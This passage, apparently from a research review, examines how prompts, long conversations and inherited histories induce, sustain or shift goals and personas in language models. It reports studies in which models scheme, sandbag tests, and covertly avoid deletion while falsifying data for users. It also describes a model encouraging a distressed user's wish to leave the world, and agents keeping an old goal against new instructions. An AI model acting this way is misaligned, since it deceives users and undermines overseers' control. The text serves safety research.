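Wolf and colleagues tested the theory on Llama 2 13B chat, a 2023 model from Meta. The theory's hypothetical bad writer can't be extracted from a network, so they trained a copy of the model to be disagreeable and used the copy's sentences as prompts for the original. The original's output became more like the copy's with each sentence. A fitted curve put the turning point at about three sentences, near where the behaviour actually changed, and a default aligning prompt delayed the change by about one sentence. These results are decent support for the dynamics but weaker support for the mixture, because any model that imitates its context would show something similar. The theorem gives only an upper limit on the prompt length needed. Shorter prompts may work, which could be why Bhargava and colleagues found so little connection between a token's rarity and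 the length of the prompt that produced it.

The constant factor per exchange is more doubtful. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, also treat a prompt as evidence that updates a model's belief about which persona it should portray, but they let the evidence accumulate more slowly than the number of examples. In their model the logarithm of the odds after $N$ examples is

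$$b + \gamma N^{r},$$

where $b$ is the logarithm of the starting odds, $\gamma$ here is the weight of the first example, and $r$ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes each further example count for less. Setting $r=1$ gives back the constant factor.

The exponent matters a lot in long conversations. Suppose, for illustration, that $r=0.5$ and the first exchange still multiplies the odds by 4. Reaching even odds from one to a million then takes about 100 exchanges instead of 10, and from one to a billion about 224 instead of 15. Making the behaviour a thousand times rarer therefore adds about 124 exchanges, which could well be longer than the conversation. Wolf and colleagues note that their result also holds if $\beta$ shrinks towards zero as a power of the prompt's length. The claim that some prompt exists therefore holds under weaker assumptions than the claim that it is short.

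Bigelow and colleagues tested their version mainly on Llama-3.1-8B. They showed it up to 128 made-up exchanges in which the assistant agreed or disagreed with statements as a psychopath, a narcissist or a moral nihilist would, and then measured how likely it was to answer the next question in character. As the number of exchanges grew, the probability stayed low, then rose steeply and levelled off. They also tried activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to the network's internal activity, and found that it acted like a change in the starting odds. Steering towards a persona reduced the number of exchanges needed for it to take over, and steering away increased it. Their formula predicted that number with a correlation of 0.97.

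The fit is impressive, but the cases were favorable. The experiment used personas that the model was expected to adopt almost completely within 128 examples, so the data contain few or no personas that resist. The predictions were for new steering strengths on the same personas, and the formula describes averages over many prompts. The result is still worrying for anyone who tests models with short prompts, because the first few examples gave little sign of the later jump.

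The effect of examples in a prompt also depends on how the prompt frames them. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) studies emergent misalignment in context, where examples of bad answers in one narrow area lead a model to misbehave in unrelated areas. Broad misalignment rose when the prompt presented the harmful answers as behaviour to continue, but not when it presented them as evidence to consult. The size of the effect varied with the model, the content and the apparent sender of the messages.

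This makes some sense in the mixture picture, because an assistant's own earlier answers are evidence about how it behaves, while a quoted document is evidence about someone else. But the likelihood ratio then depends on whose words they are as well as what they say, so the number of harmful sentences in a context poorly predicts the context's effect. For the booking agent, six noise complaints in other people's emails may count for less than one false reply of its own.

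A single cue can also change a model's behaviour as much as many examples can. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) studied models that developers had trained on narrow bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, and then tried to fix, for example by training them further on harmless data. The treated models behaved well on a standard test of truthfulness and on simple questions such as how to make a quick buck. When the researchers added cues from the original training to the same tests, the models again misbehaved, in ways that were absent from their training. Such a cue has an enormous likelihood ratio, so a single phrase can bring out behaviour that is extremely rare on ordinary questions. Because these models had first been through harmful training, the result doesn't show that ordinary models have similar cues.

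### From answers to goals

These results are about what a model says, not which goals it pursues. Wolf and colleagues guarantee only that the next sentence will be bad, and Bigelow and colleagues measured answers of "yes" and "no". A model can agree that it would do anything to get its way without trying to get anything, so evidence about goals has to come from agents that can act.

In *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024), Apollo Research tested models that are now old, varying how strongly the instructions emphasized a goal. When the instructions named a goal and told the model to achieve it at all costs, several models, including o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, schemed in at least some scenarios. When the instructions only stated the goal, scheming was rare but still occurred. With no goal in the instructions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet still sometimes did badly on a test on purpose,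 apparently so that it could go on being helpful, an aim it had from training.

The strong wording supplies the goal but doesn't tell the model to deceive, so this isn't quite the trivial case in which the input spells out the result. Still, it shows more about what a model can do than about what it tends to do. *SchemeArena* (2026), a set of stress tests for agents, measures the two separately by testing whether agents scheme voluntarily and whether they succeed when given guidance on how to scheme. It also measures the gap between reasoning and action, since an agent may reason about a scheme without carrying it out, or carry one out without visible reasoning about it.

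Hopman, Elstner and colleagues studied the voluntary kind in the greatest detail in *Understanding when and why agents scheme*. They built four realistic work settings in which an agent could either complete the task honestly or covertly protect itself, acquire resources or preserve its goals. They ran each configuration 100 times, or 50 in one setting, and counted the runs in which the agent covertly took the misaligned action. Without special prompting, the rate was close to zero even with the incentives at their highest, except for Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which schemed in 3% of runs in a budgeting task. In those three runs, the agent noticed that deleting itself was the cheapest option listed and falsified the data it summarised for the user.

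For the other models, a true rate of 3% would still produce no cases in 100 runs about one time in twenty. The models' outputs also rarely or never mentioned a possible test, though a model can represent that possibility internally without writing it down.

Next, the researchers added short passages to the agent's instructions that encouraged initiative and persistence. Passages written for earlier adversarial tests raised Gemini's scheming rate in the budgeting task from 3% to 91%. The same kind of passage led Grok 4 to scheme in all four settings, at rates of 3% to 20%. Passages taken from the instructions of real products mostly left the rates near zero. But one from the Comet web browser raised Gemini's rate to 59%, and the model cited the passage's wording in its reasoning to justify the deception. Comet's developers wrote that passage, presumably so that the browser assistant would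 finish its tasks.

The researchers then used Gemini with the Comet passage to see what the behaviour depended on.

| Change to the set-up | Scheming rate |
|---|---|
| None | 59% |
| Remove the tool for editing files | 7% |
| Remove all tools | 63% |
| Remove the threat of deletion | 3% |
| Make the agent's analysis one input among many | 7% |
| Set all incentives low | 1% |

Some of these results look like goal pursuit. An agent that deceives people to avoid deletion should stop when nobody threatens to delete it, and this one almost stopped. It also schemed much less when its analysis was unlikely to decide the outcome.

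The tool results are much harder to explain in that way. With no tools at all, the agent schemed in 63% of runs, so it could scheme without editing files. Yet when it lost only the file-editing tool, it mostly did not scheme. Other models responded differently, and Grok 4 schemed less with tools than without. Oddly, telling the agent that the user would read the spreadsheet later sometimes increased scheming, by up to 25%. The agent's reasoning suggests that the remark drew its attention to the chance to edit the spreadsheet first.

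Hopman and colleagues conclude that this behaviour comes mostly from associations in the prompt and less from coherent strategy. That seems right, because the prompt made a deceptive act likely under one arrangement of tools and incentives, and a nearby arrangement could make it unlikely again. "Avoid deletion" predicts what the agent does under only some of these changes, so by the behavioural definition it is at most a weak goal state. It would also be a mistake to treat a low rate as a property of the model, since adding one ordinary tool can raise it from 7% to 59%.

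### Three senses of reachable

The word "reachable" has been covering three different claims. A goal may be reachable by any input, meaning that some text exists which induces it, however long or strange. It may be reachable within a budget, meaning that such a text exists within stated limits on length, on the number of attempts, or on the channel it arrives through. Or it may be reachable in ordinary use, meaning that it arises with some appreciable probability from the inputs that people and tools really supply. If $u$ is an input, $G$ the set of contexts that make up the goal state, and $D$ the distribution of everyday inputs, the claims are

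$$\exists u:\ u \text{ leads to } G, \qquad \exists u \text{ with cost}(u)\le k:\ u \text{ leads to } G, \qquad \Pr_{u\sim D}(u \text{ leads to } G) \ge p_{\min}.$$

Wolf and colleagues' theorem supports the claim about what a prompt can induce when any input is allowed, for behaviours that fit the mixture. Once $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are known, it also supports a claim about what a prompt can induce within a budget. Ten tokens and five turns of feedback on formality are both budgets. The runs with product instructions come closest to ordinary use, but the researchers chose scenarios where scheming would be advantageous, and nobody knows how often real work resembles them.

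Goals that a model understands well enough to imitate are probably very often reachable by some input, so whether a goal is reachable at all is a weak basis for comparing models. A budget is the right measure for people who try to get around a model's safeguards, because they choose their inputs and can keep trying. The risk of an accident depends as much on the number of inputs as on the rate at which ordinary inputs induce the goal. Suppose that one ordinary staff email in ten million would make the booking agent start hoarding its meeting room. A firm that sends the agent 200 emails a day would wait about 137 years for this to happen, while a vendor that runs the same agent for 100,000 such firms would see it twice a day. To establish beforehand, with 95% confidence, that the rate was no higher than one in ten million, the vendor would have needed about 30 million test emails without a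 single case.

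## Where long conversations settle

A vendor can estimate how often a single email triggers an unwanted goal by sending test emails one at a time. Long conversations are harder to test because much of the model's input is its own earlier output, so a tendency too weak to notice in one reply may build up over fifty, fade, or swing back and forth.

A simple equation covers all these cases. Let $x_t$ be the strength of some tendency at turn $t$, such as how effusively the model thanks people, and suppose that

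$$x_{t+1} = \lambda x_t + b.$$

Here $b$ is what the model adds at every turn, and $\lambda$ is the share of the previous level that carries over. If $\lambda$ is 0, earlier warmth has no effect and the level stays at $b$. If $\lambda$ is 0.9, the level climbs and levels off at $b/(1-\lambda)$, ten times what a one-turn test would measure. If $\lambda$ is above 1, the tendency grows without limit. At 1.1, even with $b$ at zero, it is 6.7 times as strong after 20 turns. If $\lambda$ is negative, high and low turns alternate.

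### Paraphrases that alternate

The clearest example of feedback involves no conversation at all. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, had eight models paraphrase a sentence, then paraphrase the result, and so on for 15 rounds. A sentence can be reworded in a great many ways, so one might expect the text to wander. Instead it began to alternate between two versions, with small changes of wording. The researchers compared each version with the one two rounds before it and measured roughly what share of the text one would have to edit to turn one into the other. If $\bar{d}$ is the average of these shares, the strength of the cycle is

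$$\tau = 1 - \bar{d}.$$ A perfect two-step cycle has $\tau = 1$. The English scores included 0.60 for Llama3-70B, 0.81 for GPT-4o and 0.86 for Qwen2.5-7B. For comparison, a single ordinary paraphrase differed from its source by about 0.68, which corresponds to a score of 0.32.

The cycle has two steps because rewording is reversible. If a model's most likely rewording of A is B, then A is usually an acceptable rewording of B, and often the most likely one. Wang and colleagues tested this explanation by also showing the model the previous version, so that the new text had to differ from both. The cycle then had three steps. Other reversible tasks, such as translating back and forth, also produced two-step cycles.

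This is one of the few cases where researchers disturbed the state directly. They edited 5% of the text after every round. Replacing words with synonyms barely weakened the cycle (from 0.77 to 0.73), while swapping words around weakened it more (to 0.62). Neither switching at random between four prompts nor rotating between four models broke the cycle. However, at each round the software drew ten candidates and carried forward the most probable one, which favours repetition. Choosing a candidate at random weakened the cycle, so part of its strength came from the selection rule.

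The instruction matters even more than the selection rule. *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models* (2025) studied loops in which a model repeatedly transforms its own output, and found that the wording of the prompt determined how the texts developed. Under one kind of prompt, they converged on a dense region of similar meanings, while under another they kept moving and formed no lasting clusters. An attractor found under one instruction may therefore be absent under another, even with the same weights.

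### Debates between copies of one model

A model has much more freedom in a conversation than when paraphrasing. Ko and Geiping ran debates in which they gave two speakers opposing views on one of 20 topics, from the death penalty to school uniforms, and a neutral opening remark. Before comparing the replies' positions on their numerical map, they subtracted the average for each topic, so that the remaining differences came mostly from the model rather than the topic.

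They then asked how far each model's final replies lay from those of its nearest rival, compared with how widely they were scattered:

$$S(A) = \frac{\min_{B \ne A} d^2(A,B)}{W(A)}.$$

$W(A)$ is the average squared distance of model A's final replies from their centre, and $d^2(A,B)$ is the average squared distance between a final reply of A and one of B. The scores ranged from 1.50 to 4.08, and Ko and Geiping treat any score above 1 as a sign that a model has its own region.

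That threshold is too lenient, because no model could have failed it. The distance $d^2(A,B)$ always equals $W(A)$ plus the average squared distance of B's replies from A's centre, so $S$ can't fall below 1. Two models with identical sets of final replies would score 2. Four of the eight models score below 2, which means that the nearest other model's replies are closer to the scored model's centre, on average, than its own replies are.

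| Model | Separation score | Scatter across topics at the end, relative to turn 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash | 4.08 | 0.60 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 2.39 | 0.87 |
| Claude Haiku | 2.31 | 1.49 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.05 | 0.63 |
| Claude Opus (10 turns only) | 1.84 | 2.59 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 1.81 | 1.31 |
| Grok 4.1 | 1.55 | 1.48 |
| Nemotron | 1.50 | 1.51 |

The scatter also fits poorly with the idea of an attractor, which should draw conversations together. Debates on different topics became more alike for three models but moved further apart for the other five. The distance from the opening topic was still growing at the end, so some debates had probably not settled.

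Still, the model affects where a debate ends. Sorting the final replies by model gives a weakly positive clustering score (0.07 on a scale from −1 to 1), while sorting them by topic gives a slightly negative one. Trajectories also separated by model when both copies were neutral discussants, so the opposing roles don't explain the pattern. Repeating selected debates with three random seeds led to similar regions, though these regions are broad and overlap considerably.

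They also correspond to recognisable habits. Claude Haiku increasingly commented on the conversation, for example by asking whether the two sides had tested their agreement or merely found it. Nemotron repeated slogans with growing certainty. GPT-4o mini and a smaller Gemini model began exchanging compliments. Across all conversations, a judge model's rating of agreement between speakers rose from 0.28 in the first turns to 0.69 in the last.

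### When different models meet

Ko and Geiping next paired different models, to see which would change the other. Let $s_A$ and $s_B$ be the places where two models end up on a topic when each debates its own copy, and $m_A$ the place where A ends up when it debates B. The pull on A is

$$\alpha_A = \frac{(m_A - s_A)\cdot(s_B - s_A)}{\lVert s_B - s_A\rVert^2},$$

which is 0 if A makes no progress towards B's usual endpoint and 1 if it covers the whole distance in that direction. Averaged over partners, the pull ranged from 0.27 for Claude Haiku to 0.67 for GPT-4.1 nano. Paired models ended about 24% closer together than their separate endpoints, though this varied widely, from 68% for GPT-4o mini with GPT-4.1 nano to slightly below zero for Grok with Gemini Flash.

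Chance inflates the measure of pull. If a model's debate with its own copy happened to end in an unusual place, its next debate will probably end somewhere more typical, and that shift can look like movement towards the partner. The effect is largest for models whose endpoints scatter widely, such as GPT-4.1 nano. The figure for GPT-4.1 nano also comes from a single partner. Chance can't explain Claude Haiku's influence over Gemini Flash, because Gemini Flash's endpoints scatter much less than Haiku's. Gemini Flash still moved further towards Haiku than Haiku moved towards it, by 0.48 of the distance between them (95% interval 0.37 to 0.60). Haiku had no clear advantage over Qwen.

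The partner's influence also shows in the text. The judge model scored about a third of Haiku's contributions as remarks about the conversation, and other models made considerably more such remarks when talking to Haiku than when talking to copies of themselves. In a debate about banning phones in schools, Gemini Flash Lite started making them after Haiku had repeatedly turned from phones to the state of the discussion. A model's behaviour late in a conversation therefore depends on its partner as well as on its own weights and instructions, and testing a model alone or with a copy of itself can miss this.

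### The spiritual bliss pattern

The best-known end point of this kind appeared when Anthropic let copies of Claude Opus 4 talk to each other. According to Ko and Geiping's summary of Anthropic's 2025 system card, which describes the model's tests, more than 90% of these conversations moved from philosophical exploration to mutual gratitude, and finally to symbols and a very small vocabulary. Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor state.

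One possible explanation, which Ko and Geiping take from the writer Scott Alexander, is that each copy returns its partner's positive tone slightly intensified. In the equation above, $\lambda$ for warmth would be a little over 1. Because both copies share the same bias, neither corrects the other, and the warmth grows until the language can't become any more rapturous. This hypothesis would explain the slow build-up, but the phenomenon remains poorly understood.

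Something similar may happen in a newer model. Ko and Geiping stopped one debate between copies of Claude Opus 4.5 after ten turns. By then the copies had moved from arguing to writing lines such as "Stillness shared" and finally "Here." This is one selected transcript, so it doesn't show how common the pattern is.

This account does not show that the copies were trying to reach bliss. An agent with that goal should steer other conversations towards it and resist interruption, for example by returning to the subject after a request to fix a spreadsheet. If two copies drift into bliss when they have nothing else to do, we can conclude only that nothing in the conversation led them away from it.

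### The Assistant Axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for drift in the network's internal activity instead of in the text. They told each of three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) to play 275 characters, from a consultant to a ghost, and asked every character the same 240 questions under five different instructions. For each character, they averaged the internal activity over the answers that were sufficiently in character. They also averaged the activity for the model's default persona, the assistant, and subtracted the average of the characters from it. The resulting direction is the Assistant Axis, and a model's position on it indicates how closely it is behaving like its default persona.

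To check that the axis affects behaviour, the researchers added it to the network's activity or subtracted it. Pushing a model away from the assistant end made it more likely to take a role literally. When Qwen was told to act as an economist and asked where it came from, it normally named its developer, but after the push it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Stronger pushes often produced mystical, theatrical prose.

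To find out which conversations move a model along the axis, Lu and colleagues had other language models play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. Requests for help with code or writing left the models close to the assistant end. Therapy-like conversations and philosophical conversations about the nature of AI moved all three models well away from that end, regardless of which of three other models played the user.

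The drift seems to come mostly from the user's latest message. A numerical summary of that message explained between 53% and 77% of the variation in where the next reply lay on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since the previous reply. Lu and colleagues conclude that the latest message matters more than the model's earlier position. The two influences are hard to separate, because a user's message responds to everything said before. If they are right, $\lambda$ for the model alone is small, and the conversation drifts because the user keeps pushing it. The user is then part of the loop, becoming more upset or excited in response to what the model writes.

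This also means that a different kind of message can bring the model back. In one conversation, the first message told Qwen to play a broker of inside information. The model moved far along the axis and kept the persona after that message, answering several requests for unethical information. The user then asked for ordinary explanations, such as how a hobby investor should do research, and after enough of these Qwen returned to its usual range. It refused the next harmful request, for help with a fake passport, in half of the reruns. This is a single conversation, but it is closer to a test of stability than most of the work on drift, because the input changed and the researchers checked whether the state persisted.

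Lu and colleagues also tried to hold models in place with a method they call activation capping. If $h$ is the internal activity at some layer, $v$ the axis and $\tau$ here a chosen minimum, the software replaces $h$ at each token by

$$h - v\,\min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\ 0).$$

This rule raises activity along the axis to $\tau$ whenever it falls below $\tau$, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. The researchers set $\tau$ near the typical value when the model is acting as the assistant, and applied the rule to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. This reduced the rate of harmful answers by nearly 60% on prompts that tell the model to play a harmful character, with no overall loss on four tests of ability. The researchers had chosen the settings partly based on results from those prompts, so the reduction may be smaller on others.

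Capping also changed several long conversations. Without it, Llama gradually began telling a simulated user in distress that their relationship was special, and eventually endorsed the user's wish to leave the world behind. With capping, it recognised the distress and encouraged contact with other people. But the researchers replayed the same user messages in both versions, so the comparison leaves out how the better replies would probably have changed what the user wrote.

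### Whether drift levels off

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Drift No More?* that drift usually levels off, although the cases of bliss and delusion suggest that long conversations get steadily worse. They gave a test model and GPT-4.1 the same conversation and used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how much the two models' probabilities for the next words differed at each turn. In one task, the test model had to write exactly three formal bullet points while the user asked for a chattier style and personal anecdotes. In another, it played customers who wanted to exchange a product or book a flight.

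The divergence fluctuated over these short runs but did not grow steadily. Reminding the simulated customers of their goal at turns 4 and 7 lowered the average divergence by 6% to 12% and raised a judge model's rating of how well they stuck to the goal from about 2.8 to 3.4 out of 5. The higher ratings are the more useful result, because two models can word things differently while pursuing the same goal.

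The claim of an equilibrium has weaker support. Dongre and colleagues compared divergence at each turn with the change by the next turn, and found that high divergence tended to be followed by a fall. They interpreted this as a restoring force, but random variation around a fixed average gives the same result, because an unusually high value is usually followed by a more ordinary one. Plotting change against level would then give a slope of −1, which corresponds to $\lambda = 0$, or no carry-over between turns. Without reminders, the slopes were −0.96 for GPT-4.1 compared with itself, −1.05 for Llama-3.1-70B and −1.43 for Llama-3.1-8B. For the first two models, the data therefore fit no carry-over about as well as a pull back to equilibrium.

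Some estimates don't fit the theory. The estimated equilibrium for Llama-3.1-70B rose from 14.8 to 15.7 with reminders, although reminders should have lowered it. For Llama-3.1-8B with reminders, the slope was −2.44, which would make the swings grow every turn instead of settling. Eight turns are probably too few for these estimates. A flat line also can't rule out drift that both models share, since GPT-4.1 was reading the same increasingly odd conversation. The experiments are evidence against rapid, runaway drift in these tasks, but they provide little evidence about what happens after a hundred turns.

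In *Stable Personas*, Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) told seven models to portray people with strong, moderate or few signs of ADHD and to describe a working day over 18 turns, while a neutral partner asked simple follow-up questions. At turns 6, 12 and 18, the model filled in a clinical questionnaire about itself, and three raters from the same seven models scored the conversation so far on the observer version of the questionnaire. In a check on 20 separate texts, the model raters' scores agreed closely with those of five psychologists.

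| Persona and measure (scale 0–36) | Turn 6 | Turn 12 | Turn 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong signs, self-report | 28.2 | 28.4 | 28.4 |
| Strong signs, observers | 17.5 | 15.3 | 14.0 |
| Moderate signs, self-report | 16.8 | 17.1 | 16.8 |
| Moderate signs, observers | 13.2 | 11.7 | 10.8 |

The models described themselves the same way throughout, while their behaviour became less and less like the persona. The decline may be larger than it looks, because each rating covered the whole conversation up to that point. If the observers weighed all turns equally, the last six turns of the strong persona would have scored about 11 on their own. The decline ranged from 1.6 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 5.5 for GPT 5.1.

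Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues point out that the persona itself may not have faded. Later turns may have given it fewer chances to show, the neutral partner offered little to react to, and the raters may judge long texts differently. The steady self-reports are easier to explain, since the model still had the persona's description and could answer the questionnaire from it. An investigator who asks an agent what it is trying to do faces the same problem, because the agent may repeat its instructions even if they no longer predict its actions.

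### From style and persona to goals

Most of these experiments measure wording, topic or persona. They are good evidence that feedback can change a frozen model's behaviour even when its instructions stay the same, but a model can become more flattering or more mystical without acquiring a new goal. For example, a booking agent whose emails grow warmer over a week may still be booking rooms correctly.

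The debates come somewhat closer to goals, because each speaker had a position to defend. After every turn, Ko and Geiping asked the speakers how much they agreed with statements on both sides of the topic. In mixed pairs, Gemini, GPT and Qwen models tended to move towards neutral positions, and GPT models told to oppose a proposal sometimes came to support it. Grok stayed strongly supportive. The instructions assigning the views remained in the context throughout, which doesn't guarantee that a model will keep following them.

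These self-reports changed, whereas those in the ADHD study hardly did. This may be because the debaters faced counter-arguments at every turn, while the person describing a working day faced none. An assigned goal might likewise last through long stretches of neutral work but change quickly once somebody argues against it. However, a model loses nothing by changing its stated opinion on school uniforms, and neither experiment let it act on its view.

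Persona drift may matter more for its effect on how easily a model takes up harmful requests than as a goal in itself. Lu and colleagues gave Qwen a character in the first turn and asked a harmful question in the second. The further the first reply lay from the assistant end, the more often the model gave a harmful answer, with a correlation between 0.39 and 0.52 across their models. Harmful answers very rarely followed replies close to that end. Distance wasn't the only factor, since the angel and demon characters lay about equally far from the assistant end but the demon gave more harmful answers. A conversation that moves a model away from its usual persona may therefore raise the entry rate for many unwanted goals at once, before any of them is present. Testing whether a goal then lasts would take experiments in which the model has tools and a task to finish.

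## Whether agents keep, lose or inherit a goal during a task

Goal drift is an agent's gradual departure from the goal set by its instructions. Two studies have measured it in the same simulated job, where the agent can act on either the assigned goal or a rival one. A government institute has run a more serious test, in which the agent starts partway through an act of sabotage.

### A fund manager under pressure

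In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) put an agent in charge of an invented hedge fund's portfolio. They instructed it either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it held. Each step was one quarter, in which the agent received money, a list of stocks with growth forecasts, and tools to buy, sell and look up emissions. No purchase could serve both goals. In one sample quarter, forecast growth was 8% to 11% for the polluting companies and less than 2% for the clean ones.

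The researchers then added pressure towards the other goal. For example, an agent told to cut emissions received emails from pension funds that needed better returns, and news of rivals that had prospered after dropping their environmental rules. Colleagues distracted it with technical questions. Once it began to drift, the press praised the fund's new direction. None of the messages contained an instruction to change the goal. About every five quarters, the management wrote that no investments were available, which also showed the agent that its managers were present and could have changed its instructions.

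The main score compares each run with a baseline run without pressure:

$$GD = \max(0,\ \phi_b - \phi_e).$$

Here $\phi_e$ is the share of the available money that the agent put into stocks serving its assigned goal, and $\phi_b$ is the same share in the baseline. If $\phi_e$ is 60% and $\phi_b$ is 80%, the score is 0.2. A run that beats its baseline counts as zero, so random variation can only push the average up, and very small scores mean little. A second score measures inaction as the share of the final portfolio that the agent failed to move out of the wrong stocks.

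When the instructions only stated the goal, all four models drifted over 30 quarters. Drift scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 when the goal was low emissions and from 0.51 to 0.93 when it was profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, the more capable models, drifted furthest from the profit goal. Two added sentences called profit the agent's "one and only goal" and told it to ignore emissions completely. They reduced drift significantly for every model, as did a similar addition for the emissions goal. The researchers also noticed that messages worked best when they appealed to helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty. An appeal on behalf of a pension fund in need moved the agents more than a blunt demand did, so their training as considerate assistants probably explains part of the effect.

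In a harder version, the agent had to maximise profits until the fund managed $5 billion, then immediately switch by itself to its final goal of low emissions. The first phase lasted between 2 and 64 quarters, and the researchers scored the ten quarters after it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never drifted in its purchases in 240 runs, although the longest contexts exceeded 100,000 tokens. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a first phase of only 16 quarters, even without outside pressure. Drift generally grew with the length of the first phase and was larger through inaction than through purchases. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, bought almost only the right stocks but kept many of the old ones.

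At the end, the researchers asked the agents to state their goal. The answers mostly matched the agents' behaviour, unlike the steady self-descriptions of models portraying people with ADHD. In one run, Haiku could still recall the goal but no longer acted on it. It accurately recounted both phases of its instructions, then said it was now selecting stocks purely for returns. Asking can also change the answer. In one run, GPT-4o restated its goal, reviewed its portfolio and proposed selling the worst polluters.

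These four models are now old. The best of them, Sonnet, scored nearly perfectly, so the task was already too easy for it, and Arike and colleagues advise against using the task to compare later models.

### Copying earlier turns

The amount of text after the instructions can't be the main cause of drift. When Arike and colleagues replaced the whole first phase with one message of equal length that repeated a single token, drift was much lower on nearly every measure.

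They then kept the user's messages but replaced everything the agent had written and done in the first phase with random strings. Drift scores rose with the number of these nonsense turns in the context. The researchers take this as a sign that agents deep in a long context copy the pattern of their earlier turns, but they call the evidence only suggestive because most of the correlations with the original drift weren't statistically significant. Also, an agent that replies with nonsense buys nothing, which counts as maximal drift in purchases even though the agent hasn't adopted a rival goal. The test therefore shows that models copy their own turns, but it shows less clearly that copying made them keep the wrong stocks.

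In another, more convincing test, the researchers emptied the context at the end of the first phase but left the agent with the same portfolio and instructions. Drift no longer grew with the length of the first phase. This resembles deleting only the bitter mail thread from the booking agent's context, except that the researchers also deleted the agent's own record. The extra drift after longer phases therefore came from the deleted text, and the contents of the portfolio contributed little to it.

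Finally, the researchers swapped histories between the best and worst models. GPT-4o mini drifted less when it continued from Sonnet's first phase than from its own. Sonnet drifted in its purchases for the first time when it continued from GPT-4o mini's first phase. Most of these differences weren't significant either. Each model's 20 runs also continued from a single first-phase history, so they show little about how a different history would have changed the result.

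### Taking over from a weaker agent

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) made this exchange the main experiment in *Inherited Goal Drift*. They tested models from 2025, including GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They ran the last two both with and without "thinking", in which the model writes out its reasoning before it acts. They also strengthened the instructions by stating that the whole budget, including money already invested, must serve the goal.

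Their drift score looks only at the agent's present holdings:

$$GD_t = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{B_{\text{assigned}} - B_{\text{rival}}}{B_{\text{total}}},$$

where the $B$ terms are the money in stocks that serve the assigned goal, the money in stocks that serve the rival goal, and the total budget. The score is 0 if all the money serves the assigned goal and 1 if it all serves the rival. An agent that corrects its portfolio returns to 0, whereas the older score, which adds up purchases, would go on counting past mistakes. The newer score is therefore the better one for stability.

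When the goal was profit, every model except the older GPT-4o mini showed practically no drift over 30 quarters of environmental pressure. The researchers then took a 30-quarter run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted, placed it in the newer models' contexts as if it were their own history, and had them manage the fund for ten more quarters. They ran each experiment with ten random seeds.

| Model | Own history, under pressure | After taking over the drifted history | After a silent reversal of the instructions |
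|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini | Keeps the goal | Recovers | Switches |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with thinking | Keeps the goal | Usually names the right goal, recovers only partly | Switches |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Keeps the goal | Adopts the drift | Switches |
| Qwen3-235B | Keeps the goal | Adopts the drift | Keeps the old goal |

Qwen and Gemini Flash generally increased the drift they inherited. When the researchers combined the takeover with the two-phase task and a first phase of 32 quarters, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to zero drift. Most of the other models recognised that the second phase had begun and put new money into profitable stocks, but didn't sell their old holdings. Qwen had the same difficulty without a takeover. In one run it described two holdings as "prime candidates for sale" but kept them because it had received no explicit order to sell.

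The last column comes from a different test, in which each model continued from its own history. It pursued profit for 15 quarters. The researchers then rewrote the original instructions to demand low emissions, without announcing the change, and ran ten more quarters. Qwen consistently kept pursuing profit, as did Claude Sonnet 4.5 with thinking disabled. With thinking enabled, Sonnet identified the contradiction and switched to the emissions goal. In one run, it wrote that it had been doing "the complete opposite of my mandate".

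### Why this isn't forgetting

The models kept to their goal in their own 30-quarter runs, where the same instructions were similarly far back, so forgetting alone does not seem to explain the drift. The takeover changed what the history contained, and several models that then failed to recover could still state their goal.

The reversal test is stronger evidence because the instruction to pursue profit was no longer in the context by then, and only the record of the agent's reasoning and trades still pointed to profit. Two models followed that record against the new instructions. Profit had therefore become a goal that outlasted the input that induced it. The agent's earlier output sustained it at least partly, but the researchers also applied outside pressure against the new goal, which pushed the agent back towards profit.

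The takeover, too, changed more than the earlier actions. The simulation sends approving messages when a fund drifts, so GPT-4o mini's history contained praise that the newer models had never received in their own runs. The newer models also inherited a portfolio full of the wrong stocks and had to sell them to reach zero, while in their own runs they only had to keep buying the right ones. The result with the emptied context suggests that the portfolio matters less than the text, though that test used older models. Every takeover from pressure used the same GPT-4o mini run, so a different drifting history might have been easier or harder to break from.

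The choice of goals may partly explain Gemini's unusual results. Gemini drifted from profit towards low emissions when it took over, and it also moved readily from profit to low emissions when the instructions reversed. In another test, the developer's instructions asked for profit, but Gemini followed a user message immediately afterwards that asked for low emissions. A trained preference for low emissions would fit all three results, though not Gemini's steadiness under direct pressure. Arike and colleagues had also found more drift away from profit than towards it, but couldn't say whether the models' preferences or the wording of the messages caused the difference. Repeating the takeover test with the two goals swapped would help to show whether the choice of goals affected Gemini's drift.

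The test with conflicting instructions also showed that a model can rank high in following the developer and still be prone to drift. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the developer in every run, consistent with their steadiness in other tests. Qwen came next, even though it was one of the models most easily drawn away from its goal by an inherited history. Perhaps Qwen gives priority to the developer's instructions when the context is short and to its own record when the context is long. If so, a test of obedience in the first few turns would be a poor predictor of behaviour in the fortieth.

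Unclear instructions also caused part of the drift. GPT-5-mini had trouble recovering after a takeover, but it recovered consistently when the instructions included the added line about money already invested. Some of what looked like a lost goal was probably uncertainty about whether old holdings counted.

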